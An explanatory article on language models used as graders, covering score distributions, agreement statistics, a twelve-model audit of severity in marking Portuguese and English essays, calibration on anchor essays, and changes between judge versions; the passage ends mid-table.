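# Language models as judges of text: how scores depend on the evaluator, the task and the grading format

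## How a language model grades a text, and how score distributions are compared

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and then continues whatever text it receives. An LLM judge, or evaluator, is an LLM prompted to grade text, usually written by another model or by a person. Researchers use judges to rank chatbots on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Judges also mark student work and provide scores for training other models. People use LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, which works poorly for open questions with many good answers.

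The score a language model gives a text depends on the text, the model, the kind of task, and the format in which the model must answer. Separating these influences requires some knowledge of how the model arrives at a score and how two sets of scores can differ.

The practice took its present shape in the spring of 2023. *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, posted 29 March 2023) had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, rate news summaries by filling in a form. It reported that GPT-4's ratings followed human ratings more closely than any earlier automatic measure tested. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, June 2023) introduced a benchmark of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and collected about 3,000 votes from human experts on which of two answers was better. GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of the comparisons in which both sides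 picked a winner, and the experts agreed with one another on 81%. When ties are counted, the figures drop to 66% and 63%. These figures measure agreement about which answer is better, and two graders can agree on that while giving quite different scores.

### From prompt to score

A judge's prompt normally contains a description of the task, the criteria, the text to grade and the answers the judge may give. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) also includes an optional reference answer among the inputs, and lists three possible outputs: the result, an explanation of it, and feedback on how to improve the text.

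The *G-Eval* prompt for coherence, a good example of a grading prompt, begins with an instruction to rate a summary of a news article on one measure. It then gives the criterion, coherence on a scale of 1 to 5, and defines a coherent summary as one that builds from sentence to sentence instead of piling up related facts. It next lists three steps that GPT-4 itself wrote from the criterion: read the article and find its main points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear order, and assign a score. The prompt ends with the article, the summary and a blank form containing the word "Coherence" and a space for the number.

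Other prompts specify much less. The MT-Bench prompt for grading a single answer lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and sets a scale of 1 to 10, but doesn't define what a 4 or a 7 means. The prompt in *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, late 2026) gives even less detail. It mentions correctness, completeness and quality, and requires one number between a minimum and a maximum. A full rubric defines what each score means. Without such descriptions, a model's standard for a 7 comes from its training, and there is no particular reason for two models to have learned the same standard.

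Giving a model a reference answer can make it much less likely to accept a wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, in both orders, and counted how often it accepted a wrong answer as correct. With the ordinary prompt, it did so in 14 of 20 trials. When they first had GPT-4 solve each question separately and added its solution to the prompt, the count fell to 3.

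The model writes its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one. At a temperature setting of 0, the software picks the most likely token, and at higher settings it draws one at random, weighted by the probabilities. The usual practice is to keep the chosen score and discard the probabilities of the others, as Wang, Zhang and Choi note in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025). Each token depends on the ones before it, so when a judge explains before scoring, its score depends partly on its explanation. The MT-Bench prompt requires a short explanation before the rating, while the prompt of Kim and colleagues allows only the number.

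A small program then extracts the score. For MT-Bench, it searches for a number inside double square brackets, which the prompt tells the model to use. Extraction can fail when the model doesn't follow the required format. In one test by Zheng and colleagues, Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, broke the format in 1.2% to 3.8% of cases, depending on the prompt, and GPT-4 never did. Newer set-ups reduce the problem by enforcing the format in software, as in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), where the judge comparing two answers had to return A, B or TIE. If an evaluation drops unreadable replies without reporting it, each judge's average covers a slightly different set of texts.

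The last step is to average the scores. MT-Bench has 80 questions with two turns each, so a chatbot's result is the mean of 160 scores. With GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-4 itself scored 8.99, its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored 7.94, and LLaMA-13B, a Meta model without chat training, scored 2.61.

### Scoring one text or comparing two

The previous paragraphs mostly describe pointwise scoring, in which the judge grades one text at a time on an absolute scale. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two texts and picks the better one or declares a tie.

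In pairwise judging, the verdict can depend on which text comes first. To measure this, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, producing pairs of about equal quality, and showed each pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 reached the same verdict in both orders for 65% of pairs. Claude-v1 did so for 23.8%, and favoured whichever answer came first for 75%. The test was deliberately hard, since even a person would struggle to choose between some of the answers. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same text wins twice.

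Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judgements. Ten systems make 45 pairs, so one question takes 90 judgements. Pointwise scoring takes only ten, but Zheng and colleagues warned in 2023 that its absolute scores would probably fluctuate more than pairwise results if the judge model changed.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimates the highest reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, with which a single judge can separate systems, however many test items it grades. Replacing a generic pointwise rubric with MT-Bench's own template raised this ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798. When the judge compared texts in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders, the ceiling was 0.986. The paper concludes that which of two texts is better is a much better posed question than what score a text deserves.

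A model forced to choose between two answers can pick a winner even when its scores show little difference between them. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored each answer in a pair separately on a 10-point scale. The average gap was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. When asked to compare the same answers side by side, the judges still picked winners, but many of their verdicts flipped when the researchers repeated the question.

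Pointwise scores can't be reliably converted into pairwise verdicts, or the reverse. Li and colleagues point out that a text with a score of 5 may fail to beat a text with a 4 in a direct comparison, and that pairwise verdicts can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. In the MT-Bench data, GPT-4's pointwise and pairwise verdicts matched in at least 95% of the cases where both produced a winner, but in only 70% when ties were included, so most of the disagreement involves texts that are close in quality.

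Three widely used chatbot rankings, Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 and Chatbot Arena, are all based on comparing pairs of answers. But a student needs a mark, which a comparison with another student's essay doesn't provide. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of judges on human mathematical reasoning, lists rubric-based grading, educational feedback and the training of other models among the uses that need absolute scores. In these uses it matters most that one judge may give a text a 7 and another may give it a 5.

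### How two sets of scores can differ

A judge's score distribution is a count of how often it gave each possible score. When two judges grade the same texts, the most visible difference between their distributions is usually in the mean. A judge that gives lower scores than another judge or human graders is more severe, and one that gives higher scores is more lenient. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate computer break-ins, used three judges to grade the same answers. The GPT judge scored lowest, and the Claude and Gemini judges scored slightly above the average of the three, but the tested models ranked in the same order under each judge.

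Scores may also differ in spread, which is usually measured by the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a score from the mean. The standard deviation is larger for a judge that uses the whole scale than for one that gives mostly a few nearby scores.

A related and often more informative measure is the share of texts that get the most common score. Liu and colleagues observed in 2023 that one digit tends to dominate, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and that models mostly answer in whole numbers even when prompted for decimals. In the 2026 experiments of Kim and colleagues, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded 2,284 answers from 0 to 5 and gave 78.9% of them a 5. Clustering at the top can be appropriate, because a batch of mostly correct answers should score near the top. But it reduces resolution, the ability of the scores to separate texts of different quality, since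 the scores can't be used to tell which of the texts with a 5 is best.

Judges can also differ in how they rank the texts from worst to best. Two judges may have the same mean, spread and most common score and still disagree completely about which texts deserve high marks, so comparing distributions alone cannot establish that two judges agree.

When the judges use different scales, the scores need a common unit first. Normalisation maps each score linearly so that the lowest allowed value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 100:

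$$S_{\text{norm}} = \frac{S - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}} \times 100$$

A 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes 75, and a 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 becomes 80. The formula changes only the units, so a severe judge is still severe after the conversion, and the same judge might have placed the text at a different relative height on the other scale.

Correlation measures whether two judges' scores rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation is 1 when the scores, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 when they have no linear relation. Spearman's correlation is the same calculation on ranks. Adding a constant, such as ten points, to every score from one judge changes neither correlation.

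Absolute agreement is stricter because it requires the scores themselves to match. One can count exact matches or take the mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between two scores for the same text. The signed bias averages the gaps with their plus or minus signs kept, so it also gives the direction. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports all of these for two small, locally run models, measured against human ratings. LLaMA-3-8B had a Pearson correlation of 0.275, a mean absolute error of 27.71 points and a bias of +23.04. Qwen2.5-7B did better on all three, with 0.340, 18.64 and +9.54. Subtracting 23 points from every LLaMA score would remove the bias without changing the poor correlation. The two models correlated more strongly with each other (0.531) than either did with the human raters, so agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right.

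Kendall's tau compares only the order in which two judges rank texts. A pair of texts is concordant if both judges rank the same text higher, and discordant if they rank different texts higher. Tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Researchers often compute it on each system's average score to see whether switching judges would change a leaderboard.

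Ties complicate tau because a tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant, and different versions of tau treat such pairs differently. In *G-Eval*, finer-grained scoring raised the average Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.502 to 0.514 but lowered tau from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the many ties in the coarser scores, which had inflated their tau.

### Three judges and five texts

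An example with invented numbers shows how much these measures can differ. Three judges grade the same five texts from 1 to 10, and a text needs at least a 6 to pass.

| Judge | Scores for texts 1 to 5 | Mean | Standard deviation | Share on commonest score | Texts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 7.0 | 1.41 | 20% | 4 |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5.0 | 1.41 | 20% | 2 |
| C | 8, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 8.2 | 0.40 | 80% | 5 |

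A and B correlate perfectly, and tau between them is 1, so either can be used to find the best text. But A passes four texts and B passes two, so whether texts 2 and 3 pass depends on the judge. Normalisation does not remove this difference, because both judges already use the same scale. It only turns a gap of 2 points into one of 22 out of 100. Adding 2 to each of B's scores makes them match A's exactly. This is a simple case of calibration, which means adjusting a judge's scores by a fitted rule so that they match those of another judge or human graders.

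Judge C has the highest mean and gives four of the five texts the same score, 8. Its mean absolute error against A is 1.2, compared with 2 for B, so by that measure C looks like the better substitute for A, even though its scores have lost nearly all the information that B's kept. Tau between A and C depends on how ties are handled. C gives different scores to the two texts in only four of the ten pairs, and it ranks all four pairs as A does. The basic formula therefore gives 4 out of 10, or 0.4. Tau-b, a common variant that corrects for ties, gives 0.63, and leaving out the tied pairs gives 1. Calibration cannot separate the four tied texts, because any rule that takes only the score as input must turn every 8 into the same number.

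### Holding the texts fixed

Real judges are noisier than these, so some of the difference between two runs is random. The repeat baseline is how often a judge gives the same score when the prompt is unchanged. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same university group, ran seven judges twice at temperature 0, where one might expect identical replies. The share of identical scores ranged from 64% (Qwen3.5-27B on MT-Bench answers scored from 1 to 10) to 98% (Gemma-4-31B on news summaries scored from 1 to 5). Part of that gap probably comes from the scales, because a small shift in judgment is more likely to change the score on a ten-point scale than on a five-point one.

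How to read any other comparison depends on the baseline, the share of scores a judge reproduces when nothing is changed. Suppose someone rewords a prompt and 75% of the scores stay the same. As Kim and colleagues explain with a similar case, that is a large effect for a judge that normally reproduces 98% of its scores, but no visible effect for one that normally reproduces 75%.

Averages are much steadier than single scores. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions with lists as answers, an OpenAI model re-scored the answers of three chatbots five times at temperature 0.7. Between 86% and 90% of the 9,045 samples got the same score in all five runs, while each chatbot's overall result, on a scale from 0 to 1, moved by at most 0.0017. Averaging that many scores cancels random errors but not a judge's severity, which pushes every score the same way. Repetition "sharpens a biased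 estimate", according to *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that mark essays.

Apart from random variation, two sets of scores can differ because of the evaluator, the task, the grading format (the numerical range or labels the judge must use) or the texts themselves. The texts must therefore stay the same when comparing evaluators, tasks or formats. If one judge gives this year's essays an average of 7 and its replacement gives next year's an average of 6, the new judge may be harsher or the essays may be worse, and it is impossible to tell which from the averages alone.

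An experiment can isolate the effect of the evaluator by giving different models the same texts, prompt and format. A single average score per model is not enough to compare them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which studied what happens when a new model replaces an old one, found that the zero point of the scores, the order of the texts and the resolution can change independently.

An experiment can isolate the effect of the grading format by keeping the model and the texts the same and changing only the answers the model may give. Kim and colleagues did this by varying the numerical range while keeping the prompt wording, criteria, graded answers and judge the same. Such experiments are fairly new. In January 2026, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* still described the scoring scale as an underexplored variable.

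Changing the task also changes the text being graded, so the effect of the task on scores can't be isolated by holding the text fixed. If a judge averages 8 on code and 6 on legal writing, the code may have been better. Researchers can instead measure how much the scores from two judges, or two grading formats, differ on a fixed set of programs, and compare that gap with the gap between the same two on a fixed set of legal memos.

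## Twelve models marking the same student essays

Student essays suit experiments like this because researchers have published thousands of them with human marks. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (Kundu and Barbosa, 2024) tested two models on 1,783 essays by American eighth-graders, marked on a scale of 1 to 6. The two human raters averaged 4.26 and 4.27, while Meta's Llama 2 averaged 3.62 and GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, averaged 1.90. GPT-3.5's scores also correlated only weakly with those of the two raters, at 0.23 and 0.21, compared with 0.59 and 0.58 for Llama 2 and 0.72 between the raters.

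Kundu and Barbosa concluded that both models generally mark lower than people do. Later models don't all share that tendency. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) gave 1,000 school essays to 18 open-weight models (which anyone can download), using the same prompt and rubric for all of them. On a scale of 1 to 6, the models' average scores ranged from 0.49 points below the human average to 0.28 above it. Even two sizes of the same model, DeepSeek-V4, had averages 0.32 points apart.

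*LLM Judges as Raters*, which the independent researcher Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli released in August 2026, examines such differences in much more detail. Twelve models marked the same essays several times, and the analysis applies methods that exam boards have long used to check human markers.

### The essays and the judges

Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, which means fixing the hypotheses, tests and decision rules before collecting the data. This prevents a researcher from choosing whichever test gives the most striking result. Sunkavalli changed the plan once, before computing any of the main statistics.

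The 977 Portuguese essays follow the format of the ENEM, the national exam that most Brazilian universities use for admission. They come from an enlarged version of *Essay-BR* (Marinho, Anchiêta and Moura, 2021), a collection of practice essays from two public websites where evaluators mark them. An ENEM essay gets five marks, for written Portuguese, treatment of the topic, selection of arguments, the language that links the argument, and a proposal for solving the problem. Each mark runs from 0 to 200 in steps of 40, so the total runs from 0 to 1000.

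The 1,400 English essays come from four writing tasks in ASAP, a collection of American school essays that was released for a 2012 competition and also used by Kundu and Barbosa. Two trained raters marked each essay independently, so the English data show how much people differ from each other as well as how much the models differ from people.

The judges were six Claude models from Anthropic, three Nova models from Amazon, two Llama models from Meta and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. All ran on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service. Each received a fixed rubric in the language of the essay and had to return its scores in at most 100 tokens, which left no room to reason in writing first. Each judge scored every essay at least three times at temperature 0.7, except Claude Sonnet 4, which became unavailable before the English round. The study took 110,571 calls to the models and cost about $460.

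### Separating the marker from the essay

Many-facet Rasch measurement estimates one number for the quality of an essay and another for the severity of its marker. It extends a model of test questions by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, in which a person's chance of answering correctly depends only on the gap between the person's ability, $B$, and the question's difficulty, $D$. John Michael Linacre, who developed the extension in 1989, starts from that case in Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*:

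$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = B - D$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, in units called logits. An essay mark has more than two possible values, so the extended model takes two neighbouring marks at a time, such as 120 and 160, and predicts the odds of the higher one. Sunkavalli uses this version:

$$\log\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = Q_{\text{essay}} - S_{\text{judge}} - C_{\text{competency}} - R_{\text{run}} - T_k$$

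Here $P(k)$ is the probability that a judge, on a given run, gives an essay the mark $k$ for one of the five competencies the ENEM assesses. $Q_{\text{essay}}$ is the essay's quality and $S_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's severity. The other terms account for competencies on which high marks are rare ($C_{\text{competency}}$), differences between runs ($R_{\text{run}}$), and the difficulty of each step up the scale ($T_k$). The human reference has a severity of 0, so a positive $S_{\text{judge}}$ means the judge is harsher than the reference.

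Suppose an essay is equally likely to get 120 or 160 from one judge. With a judge one logit more severe, the odds of 160 rather than 120 drop from 1 to about 0.37. If the essay gets one of those two marks from the more severe judge, it has a 27% chance of getting 160.

The method is most useful when different people mark different essays. In a chapter of the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009), Thomas Eckes applied it to a German exam in which 18 trained raters shared 307 essays, with two raters for most of them. A rater with a low average might be strict or might have received weak essays. The model can separate these two effects because the raters' essays overlap, which links every rater to every other. It then estimates a "fair score", the score an essay would get from a rater of average severity. For one candidate, the correction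 raised the average from 4.33 to 4.84, which moved the rounded result from the second-highest level to the highest.

In Sunkavalli's study every judge marked every essay, so simple averages can also measure severity, and they rank the judges in the same order as the Rasch model. The check was needed because the Rasch model fits the data badly. It assumes that the five marks for an essay are independent once quality and severity are known, but the judges' marks were far more alike than this assumption allows. A Rasch scale should also work the same way whichever raters and texts are involved, which *Rating the Raters* (2026) calls invariance. Sunkavalli therefore treats the model as a description of the data and reports severity mainly in ordinary points.

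### A gap of 219 points

On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human reference and the most severe averaged 189 below it. The two were 219 points apart on a 1000-point scale, or 2.72 logits. Resampling the essays gave a 95% interval of 212 to 226 points for this gap, so the choice of essays explains little of it.

| Judge | Portuguese: average gap from human score (points out of 1000) | Portuguese: correlation with human score | English: average gap from human score (% of range) |
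|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | −19.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | −11.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | −21.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | −55 | 0.49 | −16.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | −21.7 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 | −16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 | −17.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | −31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | −17.8 |
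| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | −21.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | −18.4 |

On the English essays, all eleven remaining judges were harsher than the human raters on every task. The gap between the harshest and mildest judges was 15% to 33% of the score range, depending on the task. Llama 3.3, the only lenient judge in Portuguese, and Sonnet 4.6, the harshest in Portuguese, both fell in the middle of the group in English.

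The two human raters of the English essays differed by at most 1% of the range on average. The extremes of eleven judges will naturally be further apart than two raters, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much. In the German exam described by the Council of Europe chapter, though, the harshest and mildest of the 18 trained raters were 1.23 levels apart on a scale whose top and bottom are three levels apart, even after adjustment for the essays they had read. That is about 41% of the range, more than the gap among the models.

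The correlations in the table give no hint of any of this. All twelve lie between 0.47 and 0.56, and Opus 4.6, which has the highest, marks 147 points below the human reference. The reason is in the formula for Pearson's correlation between a judge's scores $x$ and the human scores $y$:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The calculation uses only each score's distance from the judge's own mean, $\bar{x}$, which removes the largest effect in the study, the difference between judges' average scores.

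In the Portuguese scores, differences between essays and between topics account for 60.2% of the variance, and the judges' overall severity accounts for 16.7%. Disagreements between judges about particular essays add 14.3%, and differences between repeated runs add 7.8%. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on this type of variance analysis, distinguishes error that reorders the texts from error that moves all the scores up or down. Disagreements about particular essays reorder the texts and so lower a correlation. Severity, which moves all of a judge's scores up or down, accounts for more of the variance here than those disagreements do.

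The low correlations need careful interpretation because the human scores contain errors too. On the English tasks, the best judge's correlation with one human rater ranged from 0.51 to 0.69, while a second human's correlation with the same rater ranged from 0.62 to 0.77. On one task, the best judge had a higher correlation than the second human.

### How stable a judge's severity is

To test whether the results depended on the wording of the rubric, Sunkavalli had eleven judges mark some of the essays again with a reworded version. Kendall's tau between the two severity rankings was 0.89 for Portuguese, equivalent to three of the 55 pairs of judges changing places. For English it was 0.56, equivalent to twelve pairs, and below the threshold of 0.8 set in advance. The gap between the harshest and most lenient judges was more stable; on the one English task tested, it was 33% of the range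 with the original wording and 26% with the new one. It is therefore fairly safe to say that the judges differ widely on English essays, but not to say which is the harshest.

Changing the structure of the rubric had a larger effect. When the judges gave the same Portuguese essays one overall score from 0 to 1000 instead of five separate marks, their severity changed by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the judge. One standard deviation is about 180 points. Sampling temperature had little effect, and setting it to 0 changed no judge's average by more than 9 points.

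Severity can also vary with the quality of the essay. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Some of this is a statistical artifact. An essay may reach the top fifth because its human marker was generous, and a second marker, human or machine, would then tend to score it lower. The English essays allow a fairer test because one rater's scores can be used to sort the essays and the other's to measure the gap. In that test, all eleven judges scored weak essays higher than the human rater did, and strong essays lower, on two of the four tasks. The pattern was absent on the third task and reversed on the fourth, which asked for long narratives.

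Rangel and Davalos found that every model they tested squeezed its scores into a narrower range than the human raters used. Across their 18 open-weight models, 97% of the scores were a 2, 3 or 4 out of 6, compared with 85% of the human scores. A model's average can look accurate despite this. Kimi-K2.6 averaged within 0.01 points of the human raters but still gave too few high and low scores.

### New versions and two failed predictions

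The twelve judges include five pairs in which one model is the successor of another. In every pair the newer model marked the Portuguese essays differently:

| Change of judge | Change in average score (points out of 1000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

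To check that these changes were not due to chance, Sunkavalli took the difference between the two versions on each essay, flipped its sign at random, recalculated the average and repeated this many times. All five real changes were larger than chance would produce, even allowing for the fact that there were five of them to look at. They don't share a direction, and Sonnet became milder with one update and much harsher with the next. (An update can also make a judge's scores collapse onto a few values, which is a different fault from a change in severity.)

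Sunkavalli had predicted that severity would change while quadratic weighted kappa, the usual measure of agreement for essay scoring, stayed within 0.02 of its earlier value. Kappa is 1 when two markers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance, and the quadratic version penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Unlike a correlation, it falls when one marker is consistently harsher, although one can't tell from a low kappa alone whether severity is the cause. The prediction failed for all five pairs, and in four of them kappa clearly changed. For example, it fell by roughly 0.09 to 0.13 from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6.

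The second prediction was that picking the judge with the highest kappa might favor a worse judge over a good but harsh one, if the worse judge's scale happened to be closer to the human scale. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays, subtracted it from the scores on the other half, and ranked the judges before and after. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest reversal was 0.029 in kappa, and a reversal had to exceed 0.107 to be distinguishable from the effect of random corrections. Because the test could not detect reversals below that threshold, it leaves open whether severity slightly distorts such rankings.

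### Why repeated scoring doesn't make a judge accurate

A common response to an unreliable judge is to run it several times and average the results. For each judge, Sunkavalli calculated how reproducible the average of $k$ runs is:

$$\phi(k) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rep}}/k}$$

The numerator is the variance between essays, and $\sigma^2_{\text{rep}}$ is the variance between a judge's repeated scores for the same essay. With the panel's overall figures, 13,716 and 1,877, the result is 0.88 for one run and 0.96 for three. Nine of the judges reached the preset target of 0.80 with one run, and the other three needed two. Much of the variation between runs came from the temperature setting.

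Severity doesn't appear in this formula, so a judge that takes exactly 189 points off every essay on every run would get a perfect 1.

Sunkavalli measured accuracy by root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap between two sets of scores, and used the error between the two human raters as the benchmark. On three of the four English tasks, even the best judge, averaged over three runs, had a larger error than the benchmark. On the first task, for instance, its error was 0.85 points, against 0.63 between the humans. On the fourth task, the best judge's error was slightly smaller than the humans', at 2.63 points against 2.74.

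Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, found the same combination of stability and error at three British universities. They had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark psychology assignments out of 100 and rescore 165 of them five times. Each model nearly reproduced its own marks, with reliabilities of 0.968 to 0.999. But the three models' average mark was 11.9 points too low for work that had earned a First, the top class of degree, and 11.6 points too high for work that humans had marked below 50.

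Other results are more favourable to the models. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) found that LLMs marked Estonian exam essays about as accurately as human raters and always stayed within the range of the human scores. Newer models may also have narrowed the gap. In the test by Rangel and Davalos, Claude Fable 5.1 reached a kappa of 0.748 with human raters, compared with 0.745 between two humans. That result is based on only 50 essays and has a 95% interval of 0.588 to 0.853.

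Asking a judge for several marks at once causes a separate problem called halo, where one general impression influences all the marks. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that the judges were more prone to halo than trained people, but it compared Portuguese marks from the models with English marks from the humans. When the judges marked the same English traits as the humans, none showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. Requesting each mark in a separate call roughly halved the halo among the cheaper judges.

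### Calibration and monitoring

After the planned analyses, Sunkavalli tested how well calibrating a judge on anchor essays removes its severity. Anchor essays are a small set that both the judge and human markers have scored. The simplest correction calculates the average difference between their scores on these essays (judge minus human) and subtracts it from all the judge's other scores.

Without correction, the judges' average RMSE on 400 other Portuguese essays was 191 points. Correcting the scores with ten anchor essays lowered it to 167, and using thirty or a hundred lowered it only slightly further, to 162 and 160. A correction that also adjusted the spread of the scores reached 154 with a hundred anchor essays, but this improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. A more flexible method, which matched the two distributions percentile by percentile, overfitted the small sample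 and did worse, at 178.

The effect on pass and fail decisions was much larger. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed under the human reference but failed under Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheaper judges. Calibration on 100 anchor essays cut this share to 10%. But calibration raised every score, so the share of essays that Nova Lite passed and the human reference failed rose from 1% to 16%. After calibration, Nova Lite's decisions still differed from the human reference on 26% of essays.

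The remaining errors are disagreements about individual essays, which shifting all of a judge's scores by the same amount can't remove. The squared RMSE is the square of the average gap plus the variance of the gaps around it, so we can calculate the error that a perfect correction for severity would leave. Sonnet 4.6, the harshest judge, had an RMSE of 243 points and an average gap of 189, so the correction would leave about 153, one of the smallest remaining errors of the twelve. Llama 3.3, the only lenient judge, had an RMSE of 183 and an average gap of 30, so it would leave about 181, the largest.

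A simple shift also fails when a judge uses a narrower range of marks than human markers do. Corsi and colleagues added 3.9 points to each of Claude's marks, which reduced its average error from 7.39 points to 6.71. When they also stretched the marks to match the human spread, the error rose to 7.58, because stretching enlarges a judge's mistakes along with the real differences between students. Other statistical corrections exist, but all of them are limited because a judge's score alone doesn't show which essays it has misjudged.

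A calibration applies only to the model it was made for. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 and marked the same essays again, its students would have appeared to decline by 133 points. Recalibrating the new version on 100 anchor essays reduced this false decline to 0.1 points on average, and in 95% of the simulated switches the remaining error was no more than 13 points in either direction.

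To detect such changes, Sunkavalli proposes scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions and testing whether the average difference is zero. This test detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time and gave a false alarm in about 5% of cases where nothing had changed. It could not reliably detect the 19-point change in Opus. The differences between two versions varied from essay to essay with a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points. Even at 47, the average difference over 20 essays has a standard error of about 10.5 points, so a change of 19 is hard to tell from noise. Detecting it reliably took about 100 essays.

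### Limits of the audit

All twelve judges ran on one company's platform, and the names of hosted models don't always refer to a fixed version. A difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 could therefore come partly from the software that runs them. Sunkavalli had each judge mark twelve control essays at several points to catch unannounced changes, and these checks revealed the loss of Sonnet 4. Separating a model's effect on the marks from its platform's would require running downloadable models on the researcher's own machines. The study also banned written reasoning, and a judge that explains its marks before giving them might be more or less severe.

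The Portuguese reference scores are the weakest part of the data. In the official exam, at least two reviewers mark each essay, and a third joins them if they disagree too much. The practice essays have only one set of marks each, with no record of who gave them or how many people did. Marinho and colleagues also had to convert the websites' marks to the ENEM scale. Estimates of how much harsher a judge is than human markers therefore depend on unknown markers, as do the calibration results. The comparison between judges does not depend on them, because when Sunkavalli measured each judge against the average of all the judges, the order stayed the same and the gap between the harshest and most lenient judges was still 219 points.

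## Replacing a judge with its successor

All five version changes in the essay audit moved the average mark, and *LLM Judges as Raters* found no common direction. A new version can also change more than the average. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, which Guijia Zhang and Harry Yang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology released in October 2026, separates three kinds of change that each need a different response.

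Zhang and Yang studied automated research, in which software writes research proposals and an LLM reviewer scores them. Operators of these systems replace the reviewer when a newer version comes out, and commonly assume that the new one will be harsher. Zhang and Yang tested this assumption on three families of open-weight models: Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Google's Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2. The Qwen and Mistral models stayed the same size between versions, while Gemma grew from 27 to 31 billion parameters. The researchers pinned the exact files of each model to rule out the unannounced changes that can affect a hosted judge.

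The texts were 348 proposals derived from papers submitted to machine-learning conferences between 2022 and 2026. Each came with human reviewers' scores and a list of weaknesses that reviewers had confirmed. Forty-eight of them served as anchors: 12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary. Zhang and Yang pre-registered the main tests and made 14,882 calls to the judges.

### Origin, order and resolution

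Zhang and Yang describe version $v$ of a judge with one formula:

$$s_v(x) = g_v(w_v \cdot z(x) + b_v)$$

Here $z(x)$ is a list of the judge's assessments of proposal $x$ on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The judge multiplies each assessment by its weight in $w_v$, adds up the results, and adds a constant, $b_v$. The function $g_v$ turns this total into a score, and a higher total always gives a higher score.

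The table uses three invented proposals and an old judge that gives soundness and novelty a weight of 0.5 each, adds nothing, and reports the total unchanged. The last three columns show the effect of changing only $b$, only $w$ or only $g$.

| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old score | New $b$ | New $w$ | New $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
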